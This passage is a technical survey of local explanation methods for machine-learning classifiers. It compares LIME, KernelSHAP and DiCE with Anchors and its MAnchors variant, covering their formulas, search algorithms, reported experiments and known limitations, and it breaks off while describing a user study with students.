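# Anchors, LEMNA and generative counterfactual explanations compared with SHAP, LIME and DiCE

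## What do LIME, SHAP and DiCE tell you about a prediction?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new inputs into classes. It may label a file as malware, a scan as diseased or a loan application as a bad risk. The most accurate classifiers are often neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and their parameters do little to explain why a particular input got its label. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses a small neural network to predict law students' grades, and even that network has 941 weights.

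Local explanation methods explain a classifier's predictions one at a time, without changing the classifier. LIME, SHAP and DiCE are three in common use. LIME and SHAP produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature (an applicant's income, a word in an email) a number for its contribution to the prediction. DiCE produces counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the input that the classifier gives a different, chosen label. Among the alternatives, Anchors returns an if-then rule, and the prediction almost always stays the same when the rule holds. LEMNA, built for security models such as malware detectors, returns ranked features. Generative counterfactual methods use a model of the data to propose altered inputs that look real.

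The methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A black-box method only sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, so it works on any classifier, including one behind a company's web interface. LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, are black-box methods. A white-box method uses the model's parameters or its gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. DiCE in its original form is white-box because it searches by following gradients.

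### One decision, three questions

People who ask why a classifier made a decision may want to know which features mattered, what was sufficient for the outcome, or what change would alter it. The answers differ even for a very simple model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ as a running example. It can be read as a loan rule in which $x_1$ is 1 for a steady income, $x_2$ is 1 for low debt, and the bank approves only when both are 1. If an applicant has both, then both features mattered, and an even split gives each half the credit. Only the two together were sufficient, because an applicant with a steady income may still carry too much debt. Losing either one would reverse the decision.

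Sufficiency has a formal definition. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, describe a sufficient reason as a set $S$ of features that fixes the outcome: as long as they keep their values, no change to the other features alters the output. Such sets tend to be long. In an invented loan example, a full guarantee of approval takes six conditions, among them citizenship, income, debt and length of employment. Two of the six, an income of at least 65k and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%, do nearly as well, since only 2% of the applicants who meet both would get a different decision. That 2% is the error

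$$\mathbb{P}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(z)\neq f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\right],$$

where $x$ is the input and $f$ the classifier. $\mathcal{D}$ is the perturbation distribution, the rule by which an explainer draws altered copies $z$ of the input to test the model on. A different $\mathcal{D}$ gives a different error for the same model. Anchors searches for short conditions of this kind with high precision, which is one minus the error.

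LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature mattered to a prediction, and DiCE searches for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. None of the three searches for conditions sufficient to produce the prediction.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave almost linearly near one input. LIME therefore fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near that input, and presents the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation. It works as follows:

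1. Describe the input as a list of parts that can be on or off, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make perturbed copies by keeping a random subset of the parts. In a text the other words disappear, and in an image the other patches turn grey.
3. Send each copy to the classifier and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-\mathrm{dist}(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width.
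5. Pick at most $K$ parts with the lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and fit their weights by weighted least squares.

Together the steps approximate the solution of

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $G$ is the set of linear models, $z'$ is the on/off description of the perturbed copy $z$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a complexity penalty that is infinite for a model with more than $K$ nonzero weights. LIME outputs a short list of features, each with a sign. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

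LIME did well in its first tests, in 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features LIME should find, and it recovered more than 90% of them. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After 27 graduate students saw LIME's output, the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. But the students all had some training in machine learning, and the flaw was very obvious.

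Koriche and colleagues found in 2026 that LIME's linear model systematically fails to reproduce the classifier's output at the input it explains. LIME minimises the average error over weighted samples, and nothing forces the linear model to match the classifier at the original input. Their own methods do impose that constraint. LIME sometimes fitted the surrounding samples better than these methods, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to LIME not having the constraint. Their comparison favours explainers that impose it, but LIME's weights still cannot be relied on to add up to the model's prediction.

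### SHAP: a fair division of the prediction

With SHAP the sum does come out right. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among cooperating players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when only the features in $S$ have the values of the input under explanation. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

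$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ contributes when the features in $S$ are already present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are added in random order, so $\phi_i$ is the average contribution of $i$ over all orders. In the two-feature loan rule, suppose the baseline is a person with neither a steady income nor low debt. If steady income is added first, it contributes 0 and low debt then contributes 1. If low debt is added first, it contributes 0 and steady income contributes 1, so each feature's average contribution is ½.

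Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive attribution with three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the attributions plus a base value equal the prediction.
- *Missingness*: an absent feature gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

The theorem determines the formula for a given $v$, but not $v$ itself. Sarpong and Commey think the choice of $v$ is often the most consequential one in the method.

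An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ groups of features, which is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP estimates the values with a regression instead. Like LIME, it switches features on and off, queries the model and fits a linear surrogate by weighted least squares. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's closeness weights with

$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

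where $|z'|$ is the number of features that are on. With four features, a pattern with one or three features on has weight ¼ and a pattern with two on has weight ⅛. The patterns with everything on or everything off have infinite weight, which in practice means that the surrogate must match the prediction and the base value exactly. Over all patterns the regression returns the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP normally samples a portion of them.

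These weights give KernelSHAP a very different neighbourhood from LIME's. LIME gives a copy less weight the further it is from the input, while KernelSHAP gives equal weight to a copy that keeps only one feature and a copy that loses only one, because both isolate the effect of a single feature. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) accordingly treats KernelSHAP as a local linear fit with its own perturbation distribution. When the two tools give different explanations for an input, the reason may be that they tested the model on different copies of it.

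Then there is the matter of what "off" means. A classifier needs a value for every feature, and KernelSHAP takes the missing ones from a set of background data:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\text{background}}\left[f(x_S,Z_{N\setminus S})\right].$$

The attribution depends on the background, which is the standard of comparison. If the comparison person in the loan rule has a steady income but high debt, the attribution changes from an even split between income and debt to debt alone, although the model and the applicant are the same. The usual way of filling in values also ignores how features depend on one another, so the completed input may lie outside the range of real data, as *RelShap* (2026) points out.

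Users often draw about 100 background rows at random. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP's explanations depend on this draw in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They kept the trained model and the input fixed and ran SHAP with five different seeds on four tabular data sets. For one loan applicant, whom the model refused with high confidence, one run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. They found large changes among the top features across data sets and types of model, even for confident predictions. The background draw may not be the only cause. The loan data have 16 features and therefore 65,536 possible groups of features, of which the estimator used at most 1,024, and Hwang and colleagues could not fully control this second source of randomness.

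Condensing SHAP's background data into a few cluster centres improved stability, meaning that repeated runs on one input gave more similar explanations. But those explanations could differ sharply from the ones SHAP gives with the full training data as background. Hwang and colleagues advise treating a single SHAP run as one draw from a distribution.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, a white-box attribution method often used as a comparison in later tests. It multiplies each feature's difference from a baseline input by the average gradient along the straight line between the baseline and the actual input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), another white-box method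 used for comparison, for image classifiers. LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant.

### Counterfactuals and DiCE

A ranking of features may be of little use to an applicant who has been refused a loan. "Poor credit history" can be the most important feature even if changing it wouldn't be enough to flip the decision, or if the applicant can't change it. Wachter and colleagues proposed giving such people a counterfactual instead. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000. The applicant can understand this without knowing how the model works.

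To find a counterfactual $c$ for an input $x$, they solve

$$\arg\min_{c}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(c)-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,c).$$

The first term pulls the model's output towards the target $y'$ and the second keeps $c$ close to $x$. The procedure raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,c)=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-c_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

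where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of its spread in the data. A change to a feature that varies widely from person to person thus costs less, and sums of absolute differences tend to favour changing a few features over changing many.

The choice of distance can change the counterfactual a good deal. Using the law school data, Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With a plain squared distance, and with race restricted to its two permitted codes, the search returned a previous grade-point average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7, and −1.6 for a student who had 3.7. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the search returned 2.9 and 3.5.

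Nearly every test of counterfactuals uses two measures from this line of work. Validity is whether a proposed counterfactual gets the chosen label, and proximity is how close it stays to the original input.

One counterfactual may ask for something the person cannot do. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore built DiCE to return a set of $k$ counterfactuals that differ from one another. It minimises

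$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(\mathbf{K}),\qquad \mathbf{K}_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}.$$

DiCE's prediction loss is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the output is past the decision threshold by a margin. Wachter's squared term is zero only at an exact target, so a target of 1 would lead to larger changes than the applicant needs. The determinant measures how varied the counterfactuals are. For two counterfactuals it equals $1-1/(1+\mathrm{dist}(c_1,c_2))^2$, which is zero when they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. DiCE starts from random points and follows the gradient for up to 5,000 steps. An optional last step restores slightly changed numerical features to their original values for as long as the new label holds.

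The user can constrain DiCE's search by setting a permitted range for each feature (income no higher than 200,000, for instance) and listing the features that may vary. All other features, such as race or age, then stay as they are. The user can also give a feature a higher weight in the distance, which penalizes changes to it more heavily.

In the 2019 tests, on small neural networks for income, credit and bail decisions, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, even in sets of ten. Simpler searches increasingly returned duplicates or failures as the sets grew. DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied but further from the original inputs. Some were useless as advice but still informative about the model. For one Black defendant, changing only the race to Caucasian changed the prediction from reoffending to not reoffending. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves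 race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it shows only some of what the decision depends on.

### What the three tools leave open

LIME's weights hold only near the input, and the output doesn't show how near. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a strongly curved decision surface calls for a small width, but that a reasonable width is hard or impossible to specify when the shape of the surface is unknown, as it usually is for people who need an explainer. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that the problem gets worse with many features, and that LIME's random sampling makes its results vary from run to run. Many of the variants in the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) change how LIME obtains its samples, for example by taking the input's nearest neighbours. These variants define "near" differently,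 but the user still has to judge whether the definition suits the case.

A Shapley value does not show how changing a feature would change the prediction. In the loan rule, each feature gets ½, but losing either one lowers the prediction by 1. One misreading that Sarpong and Commey found in published applied work is that raising a feature by one unit would move the prediction by $\phi_i$. A refused applicant with a large negative value for income learns that income counted against the application, relative to the background data, but not how much more income would be enough, or whether any amount would. The value also does not show cause and effect outside the model, such as whether a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay.

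DiCE gives concrete changes to a profile, and anyone with access to the classifier can check how it labels the result. But the altered profile may not describe a possible person. The objective has no term for plausibility, meaning how closely a counterfactual resembles real data. Users can set ranges only for one feature at a time, and many impossible profiles combine values that are ordinary on their own. One counterfactual gave a 22-year-old with a high-school education a professional degree, a marriage and a 57-hour working week without changing their age. In the income data, nearly 80% of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the level of education, and more than a third of those were infeasible, mostly because the person gained a degree without getting older. Mothilal and colleagues remove such cases afterwards, but only those that break a rule the user has supplied, such as that more education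 requires a higher age.

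## How does Anchors find a rule, and what does the rule guarantee?

Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in this sentence, and a reader could wrongly conclude that "not" also favors a positive label in "not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead explains the prediction with the rule that if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier will almost always label it positive. A reader can see which other sentences the rule applies to. If either word is missing, the rule gives no information about the prediction.

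### Precision and coverage

An anchor is a rule $A$, made up of one or more conditions, that is true of the input $x$ and has a precision of at least $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\cdot\mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\right]\ \ge\ \tau,\qquad A(x)=1.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\cdot\mid A)$ is the perturbation distribution restricted to copies that satisfy the rule. The indicator is 1 when the classifier gives the copy $z$ the same label as $x$, so precision is the share of these copies that keep the original label. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95.

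High precision is easy to get. A rule that lists every word of the sentence has a precision of 1, but it applies to hardly anything else. Anchors therefore looks for the rule with the most coverage,

$$\mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}[A(z)],$$

which is the share of all perturbed copies to which the rule applies. For an arbitrary classifier nobody can calculate the precision exactly, so the method estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance $\delta$ of being wrong. The full search problem is

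$$\max_A\ \mathrm{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Anchors rules involve a trade-off between precision and coverage. *ReasonX* (2026) compared Anchors with rules taken from a surrogate decision tree and found, over 100 test inputs, that requiring higher precision from Anchors produced rules with lower coverage.

The rules can be short. For a program that labels parts of speech, the anchor for "play" in "I went to a play yesterday" is that the previous word is a determiner, such as "a". In another example, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for a loan default model to predict "bad loan". For scores in the middle range, the anchor also needed a condition on the size of the loan.

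### Where the perturbed copies come from

The definition leaves $\mathcal{D}$ open, and Ribeiro and colleagues chose a different one for each kind of data.

- **Tables.** They keep the features named in the rule fixed and take the rest of the row, as a whole, from a real row of a data set. Alibi's *Anchors*, the guide to the method in an open-source library of explainers, adds that the software first sorts continuous features into bins, such as tenths of the data. A condition on age then reads "between 35 and 45" and not "exactly 38".
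- **Text.** They swap words outside the rule for random words of the same part of speech, and prefer words with a similar meaning. The copies stay the same length and read like sentences.
- **Images.** They divide the picture into patches, as LIME does, keep the patches in the rule and lay a different picture over the others. One network still recognised a beagle when the dog had no legs or was underwater.

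Ribeiro and colleagues call the composite image copies "quite unrealistic". *GANchors* (2019) proposed filling in the missing parts with a generative model, because Anchors' copies do not resemble the classifier's training data.

For text, the official code works differently from the method in the Anchors paper. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) examined the code as it stood in February 2023. By default, the code replaces words with a placeholder for an unknown word. *A Sea of Words* showed that this procedure is equivalent to masking each word outside the rule independently with probability one half. The code could also take replacement words from a language model, but it did not offer the Anchors paper's method of substituting similar words. Alibi offers all three options.

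The masking also changes what coverage means. Each word of the original survives in a copy with probability ½, so a rule of $k$ words applies to a share $2^{-k}$ of the copies, whichever words they are. The rule with the most coverage is therefore the shortest one, which is what the official code looks for. Lopardo and colleagues define coverage as the share of documents in a collection that contain the rule's words. In their example, the rule "great, not, bad, fine" for a restaurant review has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12, meaning that 12% of the reviews contain all four words. Under the masking definition, its coverage would be $2^{-4}$, or about 0.06. Coverage figures from different tools may therefore not be comparable.

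### The search

A sentence of 20 words has more than a million possible rules, so Anchors builds them up step by step:

1. Start with the empty rule, which is true of every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one more condition that is true of $x$, in every possible way.
3. Estimate the precision of these candidates and keep the best $B$ of them.
4. If a kept candidate's precision is above $\tau$ with enough confidence, it is an anchor. Remember it if it has more coverage than the best anchor so far.
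5. Go back to step 2, discarding any extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor. Stop when no candidates are left.

The discarding in step 5 is safe because an extra condition can only lower a rule's coverage.

Suppose a toy classifier labels a sentence positive if and only if it contains both "not" and "bad", and Anchors uses coin-toss masking. For "This movie is not bad", the empty rule has a precision of ¼, because both words remain in a quarter of the copies. Adding "movie" leaves the precision at ¼, while adding "not" or "bad" raises it to ½. The second round finds the rule "not, bad", which has a precision of 1. Every three-word rule has lower coverage, so the search ends.

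Anchors uses beam search, which means it keeps several rules at each step. This corrects a weakness of aLIME, an earlier version that *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented. aLIME looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough and kept only one rule at a time, so it could never undo a bad early choice.

Step 3 takes the most computation, because every estimate requires queries to the classifier. Drawing the same number of samples for every candidate would waste queries on clearly poor rules and leave too few for good rules that are hard to tell apart. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice among candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Each candidate rule corresponds to a machine. For each play, Anchors draws one perturbed copy that satisfies the rule and queries the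 classifier. The reward is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so a rule's average reward is its precision.

Anchors uses an existing algorithm called KL-LUCB to decide which candidate rule to sample next. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. When a round keeps only one rule, the algorithm repeatedly draws a sample for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and another for the candidate with the highest upper bound among the rest, then updates the intervals. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen rule is then at most $\epsilon$ less precise than the best candidate. When the search keeps $B$ rules, the same guarantee applies to the least precise rule in the chosen set, compared with the least precise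 rule in the ideal set.

The intervals consist of the values that fit the observed payouts well enough. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ copies kept the label, the interval contains every $q$ with

$$n\left[\hat p\log\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\log\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\right]\le\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold that rises as $\delta$ gets smaller. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the name. These intervals are narrow when $\hat p$ is close to 1, where good anchors lie. If all $n$ copies keep their label, the lower bound is $e^{-\beta/n}$, which passes 0.95 after about $20\beta$ copies. The Hoeffding bound, a simpler kind that Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2016, would take about $200\beta$.

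A candidate selected in a round is not necessarily an anchor. If $\tau$ lies inside the confidence interval for the candidate's precision, Anchors keeps sampling until the whole interval is above or below $\tau$. The tolerance $\epsilon$ therefore affects which rules the search explores, while $\tau$ and $\delta$ set the standard for the rule it returns.

Ribeiro and colleagues used $B=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, and left studying the effect of these settings to later work. In 2018, each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes. The search can become very slow when two candidates are almost equally precise, and a larger tolerance $\epsilon$ or a cap on the number of samples prevents this.

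### Reusing earlier rules

Large language models need far more computation for each query. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation when using Anchors to explain how the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 classified the sentiment of film reviews. Their method, MAnchors, saves time by starting from rules found for earlier inputs.

Whenever MAnchors runs the ordinary search, it stores an intermediate rule that has reached a precision of 0.8 and is still general enough to be useful for other inputs. For a new input, it looks up the most similar stored input. If the two are similar enough, it translates the stored rule by replacing each condition with the closest match in the new input. For example, the rule "best", from a review that praises the best movie the writer has ever seen, becomes "nice" for a sentence about someone who was really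 nice. MAnchors then uses a little sampling to remove conditions that contribute almost nothing. The usual search continues from this rule, instead of from the empty one, until the precision reaches 0.95.

| Task and classifier | Anchors (seconds) | MAnchors (seconds) | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
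| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
| Sentiment, random forest | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
| Sentiment, Llama 3 | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |
| Images, YOLOv8 | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |

Precision hardly changed, as expected, because both methods stop at the same threshold. But the rules became longer and narrower. For Llama 3, their average length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. With Gemma 2, a smaller language model, the speed-up on one set of film reviews was 4.56×, but coverage fell by almost a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues think the extra conditions appear when the stored input was not similar enough and the translated rule starts in the wrong place. They also ran both methods with $\delta=0.6$, much laxer than the 0.05 used in 2018, so the speed-ups may differ at the original setting.

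### Choosing several anchors

One anchor describes the classifier in only a small region. To give a user a wider view, Ribeiro and colleagues select $K$ anchors that together apply to as many inputs of a validation set as possible. They first take the anchor that applies to the most inputs, then repeatedly add the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered. The objective is submodular, meaning that an anchor adds less the more anchors the user already has, so the selection made by this greedy procedure is provably close to the best possible one. On a data set about released prisoners, a randomly chosen anchor covered about 5% of the inputs, and ten anchors chosen this way covered about half.

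### What Anchors selects when the right answer is known

Lopardo and colleagues studied text classifiers simple enough that you can see which words matter. The classifiers represent each document with TF-IDF, which multiplies each word's count by a weight $v_j$ that is larger for words that few documents contain. To make the mathematics tractable, they replaced the step-by-step search with an exhaustive search over all possible rules. This search returns the shortest rule with a precision of at least 0.95, or the most precise one if several are equally short.

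The exhaustive version of Anchors never selects a word that the classifier ignores, but the official code sometimes does. Lopardo and colleagues gave the word "indie" a weight of exactly zero in a logistic model and ran the code 100 times on one document. "Indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. They suspect the approximate search is the cause. A reader of such an anchor would wrongly think that the word mattered.

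Even the exhaustive version can leave out a word that the classifier requires. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!" the anchor is correctly "very, good". If "very" occurs $m$ times, however, a copy loses every occurrence with probability $2^{-m}$, so the rule "good" alone has a precision of $1-2^{-m}$, which is 0.94 for four occurrences and 0.97 for five. With five occurrences, the shorter rule passes the threshold and the explanation omits "very". The official code behaved the same way, with some variation between runs.

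An anchor may also be one of several sufficient rules. Suppose a classifier responds to "good", or to "not" and "bad" together. If a review contains all three words, the exhaustive version of Anchors returns only "good". Lopardo and colleagues consider this satisfying because it is the smallest rule, but a user would not learn from it that "not" and "bad" together were also enough.

For a linear classifier, which adds up a weight $\lambda_j$ for each word and predicts positive if the total is above zero, they derived an approximation of the precision:

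$$\mathrm{prec}(A)\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\lambda_0+\frac12\sum_j\lambda_jv_j(m_j+a_j)}{\sqrt{\frac14\sum_j\lambda_j^2v_j^2(m_j-a_j)}}\right).$$

Word $j$ occurs $m_j$ times in the document, and the rule fixes $a_j$ of these occurrences. $\lambda_0$ is a constant and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average score of the masked copies, in which fixed occurrences count fully and the others count half. The denominator is the spread of the score. Fixing a word with a large positive $\lambda_jv_j$ raises the average most. Under a condition on $\lambda_0$, the search based on this approximation adds words in decreasing order of $\lambda_jv_j$ until the rule is precise enough, and never includes a word that counts against the prediction.

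They tested this on the official code by comparing its anchors with the same number of top-ranked words, using the Jaccard similarity (the number of words two lists share divided by the number that appear in either). For logistic models on three sets of reviews, the average similarity was between 0.32 and 0.69. It rose to between 0.59 and 0.82 for predictions with a probability under 0.75. When the classifier is very confident, many short rules pass the threshold, and the official code returns one of them more or less at random. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the code is not designed to return the best anchor.

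Experiments showed a similar pattern in neural networks, though there is no proof. In networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, the anchors tended to consist of the words with the largest product of gradient and $v_j$. The similarity between the anchors and these words was between 0.45 and 0.76 over all positive predictions, and between 0.68 and 0.83 for those with a probability under 0.75. A user with access to the gradients could therefore get a similar list of words much faster with a white-box method. In a small test on 50 restaurant reviews, the pattern also held when a language model supplied the replacement words, but using the language model was ten times slower and gave longer anchors.

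### What the guarantee covers

An anchor guarantees, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the classifier gives the same label to at least a share $\tau$ of the copies that satisfy the rule. The label itself may be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about pictures, and for a picture of a dog they found the one-word anchor "What". The system answered "dog" when asked what animal was in the picture, but also when asked what floor was in it. This precise rule was useful because it exposed a fault.

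The share is also calculated from the copies, not from real cases. For tables, Anchors makes each copy by taking a random row and overwriting the features named in the rule. If the rule contains "never married", some copies may combine that with the relationship "husband" from the random row. A precision of 0.95 therefore does not mean that 95% of the real people who meet the conditions get the same prediction.

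An anchor gives conditions that are nearly sufficient for a model's prediction, but it does not show causes. One anchor for a model that predicts rearrest was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions. The anchor is not evidence that any of these features makes people reoffend, and it does not show whether the model would have predicted the same for a white defendant with the same record.

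Some anchors meet the standard and are still of little use. In one case the model gave an income above $50,000 a probability of only 0.57, and the anchor needed nine of the person's twelve features. It shows little more than that the case is close to the decision boundary. The empty rule can also be an anchor. If 97% of all copies get the same label, which can happen when one class is much more common than the other, no condition is needed to reach 0.95. There may also be no rule that reaches the threshold, because inputs in the same bins can get different labels. Alibi then returns the rule with the highest coverage even though it fails the test, so users should check the precision reported with it.

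An anchor with a precision of 0.95 also allows exceptions. Two anchors with different predictions may apply to the same input, which must then be an exception to one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) thought such conflicts were possible but unlikely, and suggested warning the user when one occurs and perhaps raising $\tau$. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, used a logic solver to look for conflicts and found that Anchors does not prevent them. They checked whether a consistent input could satisfy both rules, not how often such inputs occur, so conflicts may still be rare in practice. For text, *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) describes explanations that hold for every permitted perturbation and so have a precision of exactly 1. The same method can add the fewest words needed to give an existing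 anchor this property.

How much an anchor reveals about the rest of a model depends on what the user already knows about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. They measure complexity by how well the models in the set can fit random labels. They proved that anchors are not informative if the model could be any decision tree. A tree of unlimited size can make tiny exceptions anywhere, so a rule with a precision of 0.95 does not determine the label of any other particular input. Anchors become informative if the user knows the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such properties of a model along with its explanations.

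## When do anchors serve people better than feature weights?

Unlike a list of feature weights, an anchor makes clear which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues expected this to help people predict what a model will do with inputs they have not seen. They tested the idea in 2018, first with simulated users and then with students, and anchors did very well both times. Later studies gave people other tasks, and LIME did better in most of those.

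### Simulated users

The simulation used three data sets. Adult contains census data, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other two cover rearrests of released prisoners and loans that went bad. For each data set, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. A simulated user received the explanation of one prediction and applied it to a separate test set. The user's precision is the share of their guesses that match the model's output, and their coverage is the share of test rows for which they make a guess.

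A user with an anchor guesses the model's prediction only when the rule applies. How people use LIME's weights is less obvious, so Ribeiro and colleagues simulated two kinds of LIME user. The naive user applies the weights to every row, however far it is from the original input. The tuned user guesses only when the weights give a probability above a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set separately for each model so that the tuned user's average precision matched the anchor user's.

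| Data and model | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Adult, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Adult, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, logistic | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
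| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The anchor search required a precision of 0.95 on perturbed copies, and this carried over fairly well to the test rows, which were real data. But the two precision columns are not directly comparable, because the naive LIME user guesses for every row, while the anchor user guesses for between 1% and 29% of them.

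The tuned user removes that difference, and neither method then clearly won on coverage. LIME covered about twice as much as anchors on Adult, anchors covered two to three times as much as LIME on the loan data, and the rearrest results were mixed. But no real person could be the tuned user, because Ribeiro and colleagues found the thresholds by looking at the test set. Those thresholds ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between models trained on the same data. An anchor needs no threshold, because its conditions either hold or do not. When the simulated user saw several explanations, chosen to cover as many inputs as possible, anchors also covered more than LIME at the same precision.

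### The 26 students

The participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the Adult and rearrest models, each student looked at ten predictions without explanations, then at one explanation, and then at a second. After each stage, they predicted the model's output for ten random test rows. Students who saw LIME explanations for one data set saw anchors for the other. For a system that answers questions about pictures, the students predicted its answers to 20 questions before and after seeing an explanation.

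Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students to predict only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know", so coverage here means how often the students thought they knew the answer.

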